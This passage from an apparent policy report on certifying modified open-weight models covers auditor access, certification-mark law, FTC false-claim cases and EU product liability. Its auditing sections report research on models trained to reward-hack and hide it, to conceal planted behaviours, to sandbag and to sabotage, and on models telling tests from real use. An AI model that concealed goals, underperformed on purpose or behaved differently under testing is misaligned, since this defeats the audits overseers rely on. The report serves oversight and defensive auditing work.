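A certifier can meet much of this objection by holding someone accountable without making the volunteer's name public. The volunteer could sign under a pseudonym and give the certifier a legal name in confidence, although the certifier would then have to protect a list that some governments might want. Alternatively, an identifiable sponsor could apply. The hospital could submit the volunteer's copy, alone or with other hospitals that share the cost, and agree to report faults. The certifier would name the file and the sponsor on the certificate and state that nobody had verified who made the change. It should not rely on the volunteer's claims about the training data or promises about a later version.

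## What testers can find with different kinds of access

Once a university group has confirmed that it has the right file, it can run an open-weight model on its own machines, examine its internal activity and retrain it. This is more than outside testers of a closed model can usually do. The UK AI Security Institute recommends full access for audits of open-weight models, because testers who see only inputs and outputs can't assess what a model might do after somebody modifies it. But a weights file doesn't contain the modifier's training examples or any record of how the training went.

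### Who has what

| Kind of access | What it lets a tester do | Who has it for the volunteer's copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs | Send test calls and read the replies | Anyone who can reach a running copy |
| Weights | Examine internal activity, compare the model with its parent, retrain it | Anyone who downloads the file |
| Fine-tuning data | Look for examples that teach bad habits | The firm |
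| Base model's training data | Check what the model could have learned before fine-tuning | The laboratory |
| Developers' records | Count failed training runs, read earlier test results, question staff | The laboratory, the firm and the volunteer, each for their own work |

Nobody in the hospital example has all five. The laboratory has never seen the firm's transcripts, which the firm may not be free to share because they record patients' calls. The volunteer added no training data but knows which software and settings produced the 4-bit file. The university group starts with only the outputs and the weights.

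Longer chains make this worse because each stage adds someone whose data and records a tester might need. Casper and colleagues note that these stages are often spread across several countries and that model cards often omit how much training data the developer filtered.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors of the leading AI companies see training processes and internal decision records and interview staff. An auditor could negotiate that access with one company, but would need three agreements to get it for the volunteer's copy, one of them with a person who may be anonymous.

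### How much the fine-tuning data adds

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) measured how well an AI auditor could tell harmful fine-tuning from harmless. The researchers used eight OpenAI models fine-tuned to be harmful in ways that ordinary checks miss, and five fine-tuned on harmless data. The auditor examined each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score. The table shows how often it caught the harmful models at a risk-score threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms.

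| What the auditor could use | Harmful models caught |
| --- | --- |
| Questions to the model before and after fine-tuning | 1.4% |
| A standard set of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The fine-tuning data | 23.1% |
| All three | 35.6% |
| Questions, data, summaries of the data, code, and harmful requests adapted to the model | 56.2% |

The exact figures are fragile because each set of tools had only 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1 per cent false alarm rate means one false alarm. When no false alarms were allowed, the largest set of tools caught 6.2 per cent, while a smaller set that included the fine-tuning data caught 45.3 per cent. But at every threshold Egler and colleagues report, the best result came from a set that included that data.

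The auditor had no access to weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much that access could have made up for the missing data. It can't replace the data completely. A host could measure how far a derivative's weights have moved from its parent's, but *SilentCall* (2026) points out that all fine-tuning moves the weights, so movement alone doesn't show that the derivative is harmful. The host would need to compare it with a harmless model trained in the same way on the same data without the harmful part, and only someone with the modifier's data could make one.

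### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025 Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a hidden goal in a model. They trained the model to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that rates replies during training, by exploiting flaws in its ratings. They also trained it to conceal this goal. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the goal. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

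Anthropic later set the same challenge for AI agents. The agents could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which help to show what a model's internal activity represents. One agent working alone found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and tended to fixate on early guesses. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the interpretability tools and the search of the training data as key to success. In one case, an agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by talking to it. Anthropic used this challenge to develop the agents, so they may do worse on other models.

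The university group could use interpretability tools on the volunteer's copy, but it couldn't search the transcripts without the firm's help.

Testers can also find a model's odd behaviours more easily than the goal behind them. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small adapter that makes a model describe what it has learned from fine-tuning. They attached it to a replica of Anthropic's model, which had 52 odd behaviours that served its hidden goal. With the adapter, the replica described 16 of them, up from two, but never stated the goal.

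### AuditBench and later tests

To test auditors on more than one model with one hidden goal, Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a subtle preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI investigator examined each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

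The table combines their results with those of Shenoy and colleagues and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026).

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | Outputs | 35.5% | All 56 |
| Many varied prompts in raw text, without chat formatting | Outputs, with full control of the input | 58.0% | All 56 |
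| Original honesty steering, which alters internal activity to make replies more honest | Weights | 22.3% | All 56 |
| Introspection adapter | Weights | 59% | All 56 |
| Improved honesty steering | Weights | About 83–91% | Only those trained on documents describing the behaviour |

Access to weights therefore doesn't guarantee a better audit. Original honesty steering made the investigator less successful, because models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which led it to follow false leads. The introspection adapter scored only about one point higher than the best prompting tool. Shenoy and colleagues reported a wider lead, but they used a score of 53 per cent for the rival tool, and the current version of AuditBench gives 58.0.

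Open weights help even with prompting, because someone who has downloaded a model controls every character it receives, whereas a hosted chat service may apply its own formatting.

The investigator's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the original tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. A certifier examining a model that someone else has modified won't know which group it resembles, or whether there is anything to find. Every AuditBench model has something to find and the investigator knows it, so the success rates don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model.

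Testers with access to the weights can also compare a derivative with its base model. Kocher and colleagues did this by looking for words that the derivative had become more likely to use. On a model with planted biases, a single pass over ordinary text found words related to about a third of the biases. The method needs no fine-tuning data, but a tester still has to work out what the words mean.

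Testers who can retrain a model can also use that access to look for hidden behaviours. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small part of the adapter's weights to change. Models that already had the behaviour in hidden form learned to show it openly much faster than models without it. The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from their base model. It also worked on a fault that nobody had planted, a Qwen model's tendency to say it had run code when it hadn't. However, the tester must first suspect a particular behaviour, and Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

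*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical models and asked an AI auditor to find them. The auditor was best at finding race bias and worst at finding age bias. Tools that use the weights all helped it find race bias, but one of them made it worse at finding age bias. A hospital worried about how its telephone line treats older callers should therefore ask for a test for age bias specifically, because a general search might miss it.

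Auditors do better when a model isn't hiding anything. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a person and an AI agent five models to audit together. The researchers had trained three of the models to sabotage Anthropic but hadn't trained them to conceal it. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. Five models are too few to give a reliable success rate, but the firm's mistakes are more likely to resemble this case than a deliberately concealed goal, since the firm has no reason to train its model to hide them.

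### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its safety score will overstate how safely it behaves in real use. A model could also behave worse in a test if it detects that its actions are simulated and have no consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts of tests and real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the four open ones scored between 0.78 and 0.81. In each family of closed models, the newest did best.

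These scores measure what models can recognise when asked. They don't measure how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it then acts differently. But they weaken the earlier calculation from 3,000 clean calls, which assumes that the model treats test calls like real ones.

The hospital's testers could make test calls harder for the model to recognise by basing them on real calls, including the hesitations and changes of subject. With the weights, they could also alter the internal activity associated with recognising a test and see whether the model's advice changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which such changes affected safety-related behaviour. They recommend publishing a measure of evaluation awareness next to each safety result. A certifier could add this measure to the certificate.

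### What a tester can sign

| Statement on the certificate | What the tester needs |
| --- | --- |
| This file gave the right advice in all 3,000 test calls of a stated kind. | Weights |
| It did no worse on those calls than the firm's 16-bit version. | Both models' weights |
| Two weeks of retraining did not produce a stated dangerous capability. | Weights and enough computing power |
| A 50-hour search with stated tools found no hidden behaviour. | Weights |
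| The firm's transcripts contain no example of a receptionist delaying an urgent caller. | Fine-tuning data |
| The firm trained four versions, and only this one passed. | The firm's records |
| The laboratory removed a stated subject from the pretraining data. | The base model's training data |
| The model has no hidden objective. | Nobody can sign this |
| The model will behave in use as it did in testing. | Nobody can sign this |

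A tester can't verify the statement about the transcripts just by inspecting the files, because the firm could hand over a clean set and train on another. The tester would want proof of which data the firm used, which training inside a secure enclave could provide, for example. Patients' privacy need not rule out such a check. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team see sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

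The statement about a 50-hour search is true but easy to overvalue. Suppose one derivative in 100 is harmful, and an audit works as well as the best one in Egler and colleagues' table. About one in 225 of the derivatives that pass would be harmful. If the auditor can only ask the model questions, the figure remains about one in 100, so a buyer learns almost nothing from a pass. A certificate that reports a search should state how often the same search finds known problems in test models.

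No amount of access would justify the last two statements. A model can underperform on purpose, so a poor score on a test of dangerous capability doesn't prove that the capability is missing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) acknowledges that, in theory, someone can also plant behaviour that no tester could detect.

### What testing costs

Running a fixed test is cheap. At the $0.12 per 100,000 tokens that Schnabl and colleagues measured on a graphics card without an enclave, 3,000 calls of 250 tokens each would cost about 90 cents. Judging the answers would cost far more, because a nurse who spent two minutes on each transcript would need 100 hours.

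An open-ended search by people also takes a lot of work. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, gave a team at the UK AI Security Institute five models and asked which were underperforming on purpose. The team had 160 person-hours, then another 80 with permission to retrain the models, for an average of 48 hours per model, not counting preparation. It classified one model correctly in the first stage and two in the second. In the first stage it also wrongly judged all three harmless models to be underperforming on purpose, so a certifier relying on its verdicts would have refused to certify them.

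Testing the roughly 44,000 models that account for nearly all downloads on Hugging Face would take 2.1 million hours at 48 hours each, or about 1,300 people working for a year. Testing the 200 or so new Qwen derivatives that appear each day would require another 2,200 people working full time.

AI investigators need much less human labour. In AuditBench, each investigation ended after the investigator had written 25,000 tokens, or about 19,000 words. Investigating each of the 44,000 models once would take 1.1 billion tokens, and running the models and tools would cost extra. People would still have to check the models that the investigators flagged. If the investigators flagged 1 per cent of harmless models, there would be about 440 false alarms. At 48 hours each, checking them would occupy about 13 people for a year, which a public body or a large host could afford. But at that false alarm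 rate, Egler and colleagues' best auditor missed over two-fifths of the harmful models, and it had fine-tuning data that most modifiers don't publish.

Certifiers could also reuse one tool across a family of derivatives. Shenoy and colleagues trained their main introspection adapter on about 600 specially made derivatives of one base model, and testers can now attach it to any other derivative of that base. A laboratory could publish such an adapter with each new base model. The adapter would be better at revealing behaviours the firm had added than those already in the base model. In a test of two behaviours, models described them in 22 to 26 per cent of replies when fine-tuning had introduced them, but in only 8 to 10 per cent when the base model already had them.

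## Certification marks, model names and false safety claims

People choosing a model usually see its name and any badge on its page before they see a test report. A badge might mean that a university group ran 3,000 test calls, or the modifier might have added it without any testing. Trade mark law and false advertising law give some of these names and badges a legal meaning, but legislators designed both for people doing business, and many modifiers don't work commercially.

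### What the owner of a certification mark must do

An ordinary trade mark shows which business a product comes from, while a certification mark shows that goods from other businesses meet the mark owner's standard. The owner of an ordinary mark puts it on its own goods. According to the EU's trade mark office, EUIPO, certified users may use a certification mark but its owner may not. A self-awarded badge has no outside owner and often no written standard.

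The U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* section, 15 U.S.C. 1064, sets out how an owner can lose a certification mark. The EU's rules are in Articles 83 to 93 of Regulation 2017/1001, available on EUR-Lex (2025). They impose similar duties, with one important difference:

| Duty | United States | EU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control the mark | Must control how others use it | Must take reasonable steps to prevent misuse |
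| Treat applicants alike | May not discriminate against anyone who meets the standard | Conditions may not discriminate without good reason |
| Stay out of the market | May not produce or market goods that carry the mark | May not run a business that supplies goods of the kind certified |

An EU applicant must also file regulations of use. According to IPPT's *Article 17*, these must state which characteristics the mark certifies, how the certifier tests them, who may use the mark and what sanctions apply. An applicant would find it hard to register "safety aligned" without answering most of the questions that a minimum safety claim must answer.

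The duty of control does not require perfection. In a US case reproduced on vLex, Midwest Plastic Fabricators tried to cancel UL's mark registrations, partly because some plastic pipe fittings carrying the marks had failed impact tests. Midwest also cited testimony from UL's president that the mark represented the manufacturer's declaration, not UL's. In 1990 the appeals court upheld the registrations because UL had exercised reasonable control.

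Reasonable control over a certification mark is harder to maintain on model pages, because anyone who copies a page also copies the badge. A certifier could link each badge to its own register, where a hospital could look up the file fingerprint of its copy of the model.

A certifier must treat applicants alike. If the published standard covers only how a file behaves, a US certifier risks losing its mark if it refuses a file because the maker is anonymous. A certifier that wants to know who modified a model should therefore include identification in its standard from the start.

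### Whether a laboratory could own a mark for models

If the laboratory owned a certification mark for derivatives of its base model, it could not put the mark on its own models in the United States. The law firm Finnegan explains that an owner that sold goods under its own standard would compromise that standard. But the laboratory could sell models under its ordinary brand and let modifiers use the certification mark, since the ban covers only goods that carry the mark.

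A rival could challenge that arrangement by arguing that the laboratory helped produce the goods it was certifying, because a fine-tuned derivative consists largely of weights that the laboratory trained. The statute doesn't specify how large a part a certification mark's owner may play in producing the goods. The laboratory would have a stronger legal position if it certified derivatives of other companies' models, but it knows less about those models.

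The EU rule is stricter. A laboratory that supplies models as a business cannot own a certification mark for models, even if it never uses the mark. It could fund a separate body that supplies no models to own the mark. This might satisfy the wording of Article 83, which refers only to the applicant and does not mention subsidiaries or funders, but buyers would still have reason to ask who funded the body.

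A model developer also could not avoid the rule by buying an existing mark. Under Article 89, an owner can transfer a mark only to someone who is also eligible to own it, and under Article 91, an owner that starts supplying models can lose it. These rules do not prevent the laboratory from publishing its own test results under its brand, as a declaration.

### When a derivative carries the base model's name

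Modifiers often put the base model's name in the name of a derivative, and some licences require it. Under Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, anyone who distributes an AI model created or improved using Llama or its outputs must put "Llama" at the beginning of the model's name and display "Built with Llama". Meta licenses the word for that purpose but does not test the new model.

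Anyone may modify and redistribute the code of Mozilla's Firefox browser, but they need Mozilla's permission to call a modified version Firefox. In 2006 the Debian project, which distributes a free operating system, could not agree with Mozilla on using the name and logo with Debian's own changes. Debian renamed its version Iceweasel and used that name until 2016.

Meta's rule helps people trace a model's ancestry, while Mozilla's makes the name better evidence of who vouches for the product. Under Meta's rule, a modified model's name must begin with "Llama" whether its maker removed the model's refusals or strengthened them. The name is accurate about the model's origin, but a hospital manager could easily think it meant Meta had approved the model. The two models called DeepSeek-R1-Safe have a similar problem, since DeepSeek made neither of them.

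A model's name alone cannot reliably show both that the model derives from a laboratory's base model and that the laboratory has not tested it. A clearer system would identify the base model in the page's base-model field and reserve the laboratory's name for files the laboratory released. A volunteer who modified the model could then state on its page that it was "derived from" the base model and "not tested by" the base model's developer.

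### What control permissive licences leave

Chae and colleagues found that 61.4 per cent of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face had permissive open-source licences, most often Apache 2.0, and 17.8 per cent had custom licences that included use policies. They argue that Apache's broad grant of rights prevents a developer from restricting how people use a model. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights at all, since copyright generally requires a human author.

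A laboratory that releases a model under Apache 2.0 keeps some control over the use of its names. The licence does not grant rights to the laboratory's trade marks, except for customary use in describing where the work came from. It also requires anyone who distributes modified files to state prominently that they changed them. Under this licence, the laboratory could not stop the firm from weakening the model's safety training or from truthfully naming the base model. But it could object if the firm presented the result as the laboratory's own product or implied that the laboratory had approved it.

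### The evidence a seller needs in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US authority on misleading claims. Its *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2023) summarise the general rule that a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The seller also needs evidence for the claim.

The same guides contain the FTC's most detailed advice on seals. They concern environmental claims and are not binding, but much of their reasoning would apply to a safety badge. eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval* (2026) states that sellers remain responsible for having evidence even when an independent body has certified the product. Sellers who award themselves a seal must disclose that they did so. A seal that does not state its basis probably implies a broad benefit that nobody can prove. The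 FTC's *Green Certification Examples* contrast a seal that reads only "Green" and "Approved" with an acceptable one that adds "Biodegradable", "Recyclable" and "Compostable".

The label "safety aligned" resembles the first seal. An acceptable label might read "refers callers with listed symptoms to urgent care" and link to the test.

Two of the FTC's worked examples are relevant to who could run an AI mark. In one, most of a certifier's board comes from outside the industry, but industry members can veto changes to the standard. The FTC considers it deceptive to let buyers think that such a certifier is independent. An AI safety mark might have the same problem if the developers of base models could veto changes to its standard. In the other example, a paper company pays a certifier a reasonable fee. The FTC says the company need not disclose the fee, because buyers expect companies to pay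 for certification. The audit trial in Gujarat, where plants also paid their auditors openly, suggests that the FTC's position on fees is too relaxed.

FTC staff acted on this advice in September 2015, when they sent warning letters to five providers of environmental seals and to 32 businesses that displayed them, according to *"Green" Certifications and Seals Do Not Have FTC Approval* (2015).

### The Workado case

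One FTC case closely resembles the firm's position. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, Workado had not built, trained, fine-tuned or adequately tested the model behind the tool. The model came from Hugging Face, where Norwegian students had published it after an undergraduate project.

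The students had trained the model on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. It did well on academic text, and Workado took its accuracy figure from those results. But Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy and other everyday writing. In the students' published tests on non-academic text, the model's best accuracy was 74.5 per cent, and it recognised only 53.2 per cent of the AI-written texts.

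In announcing the case, the FTC gave 53 per cent as the tool's accuracy on general text and compared it to a coin toss, but the complaint uses that figure only for AI-written texts. If people wrote half the test texts, an overall accuracy of 74.5 per cent means that the model classified about 96 per cent of those correctly. Workado's claim was unsupported either way, but a certifier who copied the 53 per cent figure from the announcement would have misreported the test.

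The FTC's final order prohibits Workado from making claims about how well its detection products work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them. Workado must also keep that evidence and report on its compliance. Each violation could cost it up to $53,088.

The complaint was against Workado, not the students, who had published the unfavourable results along with the favourable ones. By the same reasoning, the firm could not use the laboratory's report on dangerous requests to support a claim about appointment calls. A company that sold the hospital a telephone system containing the volunteer's copy would also need its own evidence before repeating "safety aligned" in a brochure.

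### How far enforcement reaches

The hospital would keep this protection even though it is a business. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts thirteen FTC cases over false or exaggerated AI claims since 2024. Of the latest eight, seven involved claims made to businesses. In one of these seven, the FTC (2026) announced in August that Cox Media Group and two other firms had agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over false claims that their marketing service used AI to listen to conversations.

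Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues deception about it. Under this approach, a modifier who makes no safety claim faces less risk of enforcement than one who makes a careless claim, which gives modifiers a reason to leave the safety section of a model card empty. The policy may be changing. Washenko (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency subpoenaed the two large developers in October over possible harm to consumers.

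A proposed FTC policy statement could also affect modifiers who change a model's answers to comply with local rules. The FTC issued it on 1 July to explain how the ban on deception applies when developers alter outputs in response to state laws (Inside Privacy, 2026).

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats it as always unfair to display a trust mark or quality mark without the necessary authorisation, or to claim falsely that a public or private body has approved a product. The firm would break this rule if it marketed its model to consumers with a university group's mark that it had never earned. The words "safety aligned" are harder to fit into the rule because no one has the authority to approve their use. They would come under the directive's general ban on misleading claims.

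The directive protects consumers, so the hospital would have to rely on the separate EU rules on misleading advertising to businesses, or on national law. Both sets of EU rules apply only to traders. The FTC's power similarly covers only practices "in or affecting commerce", and trade mark owners can generally act only against people who use a mark in trade.

Probably none of these rules apply to the volunteer, who earns nothing from the quantized copy. They are much more likely to apply to a company that uses the volunteer's label to sell something. The practical remedy for the label itself is for the host to remove it or for the hospital to ignore it.

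### When the certifier breaks its promise

TRUSTe certified websites' privacy practices from 1997. Visitors could click on its seal to reach a page on TRUSTe's own site that showed who held the seal and until when, which is a good feature for a model certifier to copy. TRUSTe also stated publicly that it rechecked every holder each year.

In its complaint *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc*, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped the annual review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe's chief executive replied that these were under 10 per cent of all reviews. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC for failures in its privacy seal* (2014) quotes his explanation that most of the clients concerned had two-year contracts and got a review every other year. That gap might do little harm for a website with a stable privacy policy, but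 a firm that retrained its model every month could change it 23 times between two such reviews.

The second charge concerned a statement that TRUSTe had required clients to post on their websites, describing it as a non-profit organisation. TRUSTe became a for-profit company in 2008 but kept recertifying clients who still used the old text, some of them until 2013. The FTC held TRUSTe responsible for giving its clients the means to deceive. A certifier that supplied badge text such as "tested monthly" could be in the same position if it stopped testing monthly but let clients keep displaying the text.

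TRUSTe settled in 2014, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order prohibited TRUSTe from making further misstatements about its certification and required it to pay $200,000. That is less than $200 for each missed review, while a TRUSTe seal could cost a website up to $7,999 a year.

### Edelman's study of web seals

TRUSTe's seals may have misled people even when TRUSTe followed its own procedures. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared certified and uncertified sites among about half a million of the most popular websites. The sites' safety ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to check for spyware.

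| Seal | Certified sites | Untrustworthy among certified | Untrustworthy among all others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

A site with a TRUSTe seal was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as a site without one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which can be untrustworthy in more ways.

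Edelman's explanation is adverse selection, in which the people most eager to enter a scheme are the ones it should keep out. An untrustworthy site has much to gain from looking safe. If the certifier asks little of applicants, such sites apply more often than others and still pass. The certifier earns a fee for each seal it grants and nothing for a refusal, and many users take years to notice that the seal has lost its value. Consistent with this account, none of TRUSTe's 28 certified sites in January 1998 were untrustworthy by the later ratings, compared with 3.4 per cent of 1,554 in January 2006.

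A seal is good news about a product only if trustworthy applicants obtain it at a higher rate than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17 per cent of trustworthy sites and 0.38 per cent of untrustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, so a site with the seal was more likely to be untrustworthy than a site without it. Each rate depends on how many sites apply and how many of those pass. If makers of unsafe derivatives are three times as likely to apply for a safety badge as makers of safe ones, and every safe model passes, the test must reject more than two-thirds of the unsafe applicants before the badge is evidence that a model is safe.

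TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12 per cent of applicants failed, that every successful applicant had to make changes first, and that one of the four bad sites Edelman named was on its list by mistake and had never held a seal. It also objected that SiteAdvisor, on whose advisory board Edelman sat, as he disclosed, was no authority on privacy. This objection has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules for websites set no limit on junk mail or spyware, so a site could meet them and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But users tended to read the seal as a general sign of good conduct. People could similarly read "safety aligned" as a general assurance about a model that had only passed a refusal test.

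The comparison with BBBOnLine is weak evidence for strict certification. Its privacy programme examined applicants in more detail, but with only three bad sites among 287, its advantage was not statistically significant. Among sites with forms or downloads, the estimate was unfavourable to the programme, but this was not significant either. The programme was also slow. It had issued 631 certificates in total and later closed to new applicants. A strict certifier of AI models would have about 44,000 widely downloaded files to consider, so its queue could be much longer.

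### AI marks and certificates on offer

Several organisations now offer marks, grades or certificates for AI, but they cover different things:

| Scheme | What it covers | After a change of weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AILuminate, from MLCommons | Harmful answers by a named model or system | The grade still describes the old version |
| AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | A company's AI agent and the safeguards around it | The next quarterly tests may cover the new version |
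| UL Solutions' AI programme, based on its document UL 3115 | A product with AI built in | UL would have to evaluate the altered product |
| AI Verify, from Singapore | An AI system, tested against published principles | The old report describes the old system |
| CAT, from Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association | The trustworthiness of an AI product or service | The old assessment describes the old product |

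AILuminate comes closest to testing a model file, because it can grade a model without its usual filters. Its first full version, from December 2024, uses 12,000 prompts in twelve categories of harm and gives one of five grades. A model gets the top grade if fewer than 0.1 per cent of its answers, or at most 11, break the rules. The middle grades depend on how the model compares with a reference system built from other open-weight models, so "Good" means roughly as safe as those models. One category covers unqualified medical and other specialist advice, but a model could score well in it and still mishandle urgent calls.

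AIUC-1 suits the hospital's telephone system better than the volunteer's file. Independent auditors examine the company's controls each year, and testers try at least every three months to make the agent fail. If the company retrained monthly, two of every three versions could be released and replaced without being tested, unless the certificate required a test after each retraining.

Singapore's AI Verify sets no pass mark, and a company can run the tests itself. The country's authorities state that AI Verify does not guarantee that a system is safe. Korea's certificate involves an outside assessment. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, encourages developers of high-impact AI to seek certification but does not require it.

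Only some of these schemes issue certificates in the ISO/IEC sense, and none lets the volunteer's copy inherit a status from the laboratory's model. But the volunteer could submit the 4-bit file to AILuminate as a new entry and publish whatever grade it receives.

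## Who is liable when a modified or certified model causes harm

Suppose the patient calls to move her appointment and mentions that her chest has hurt since the morning. The volunteer's copy books her in for Thursday. She has a heart attack that night and survives with lasting damage. A regulator might fine a company for a false safety label, but the fine would not pay for her care, so she needs to find someone a court will order to compensate her.

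### The EU's new product liability rules

Under product liability law, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The EU's existing rules date from 1985, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether they cover software. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lists software as a product, and its preamble gives AI systems as an example.

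The preamble excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book, and does not mention model weights. A court may therefore have to decide whether a weights file is a product on its own. The question matters less once someone has built the file into a telephone system, because any tangible or intangible item can be a component.

According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the new rules cover products that first reach the market or go into use after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than in the original text. A derivative first sold in 2027 therefore comes under the new rules, even if its base model was released in 2025 and stays under the 1985 rules.

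The Directive covers death, personal injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover the hospital's own losses or discrimination alone, so a caller whom the model sorted by religion would have to rely on other laws.

Each member state must also write the Directive into national law by 9 December. In late summer, Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve states had draft laws, seven had taken first steps and five showed no public progress. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December. If a state misses the deadline, the patient generally cannot invoke the Directive against a private company there, but she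 might be able to against a public hospital, which EU law can treat as part of the state.

### The hospital and the firm

The hospital may be the easiest party for the patient to sue. The Directive counts someone who produces a product for their own use as a manufacturer. The hospital connected the volunteer's copy to a telephone line and a booking system and used the result, which arguably makes it the manufacturer of that system. Public funding would not exempt it, because the European Parliament and Council treat products made for publicly funded services as commercial. They also intend a manufacturer who builds free software into a product to be liable for defects in that software. If the hospital had bought the whole system from a company, that company would be the manufacturer.

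The firm is the manufacturer of its fine-tuned version because it developed that version and sells it under its own name. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, also counts as its manufacturer. Where product safety law does not define a substantial modification, the Directive applies its own test, which closely follows the Blue Guide's and so covers unforeseen changes that add to the risk. Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act's definition should apply to AI, so that whoever becomes a new provider under that Act automatically becomes a new manufacturer too. Even if courts agree, a firm whose changes fall below the AI Act's threshold could still be liable for software it sells as its own.

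But the hospital did not run the firm's file. The firm escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably did not exist when it released its version. To test this, the firm could replay the patient's call on the 16-bit model. If that model sends her to the emergency department every time and the 4-bit copy does not, quantization is the likely cause.

Modifiers have a further defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that their change did not affect. Since fine-tuning can affect any part of a model's behaviour, the firm would have to show that the laboratory's base model gives the same bad advice.

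The "safety aligned" label could count against a seller. A court judges whether a product is defective by the safety the public is entitled to expect, taking into account how the product is presented and labelled. A warning on a model card that the model "may generate harmful content" would not alone make a defective model safe.

### The volunteer and the laboratory

The volunteer has two protections. The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the weights do not qualify as open-source software, which is also uncertain under the Cyber Resilience Act, the volunteer can still argue that a file given away as a hobby was never put on the market. Charging for the file would remove both protections. The patient could also sue the volunteer for negligence under national law, for example for describing the model as "safety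 aligned" without testing it, but she would first have to identify the volunteer.

The host is also hard to hold liable because, as under the Cyber Resilience Act, hosting free software does not normally count as supplying it. A platform where consumers buy from traders can be liable if it makes a product look like its own and then fails to identify a responsible company within a month, but a site offering free model downloads does not fit that description well.

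The laboratory is more exposed to liability than the volunteer. A company that gives away a model to promote its other business is still acting commercially, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The laboratory could argue that the defect arose after release or that the finished product's design caused it. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Member states may exclude this last defence, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to do so.

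The Directive treats a change as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. An open licence authorises everyone to modify the model, so a literal reading could leave the laboratory responsible for every derivative, including one that somebody trained to cause harm. Courts do not seem to have addressed this problem. The preamble suggests a narrower reading, under which a manufacturer does not consent to an added component merely by making the addition technically possible or failing to prohibit it. But that passage concerns components, and an open licence gives permission rather than merely failing to prohibit changes. A court could sensibly require consent to the particular change. Hacker and Holweg assume that the original provider has no control over the modified model.

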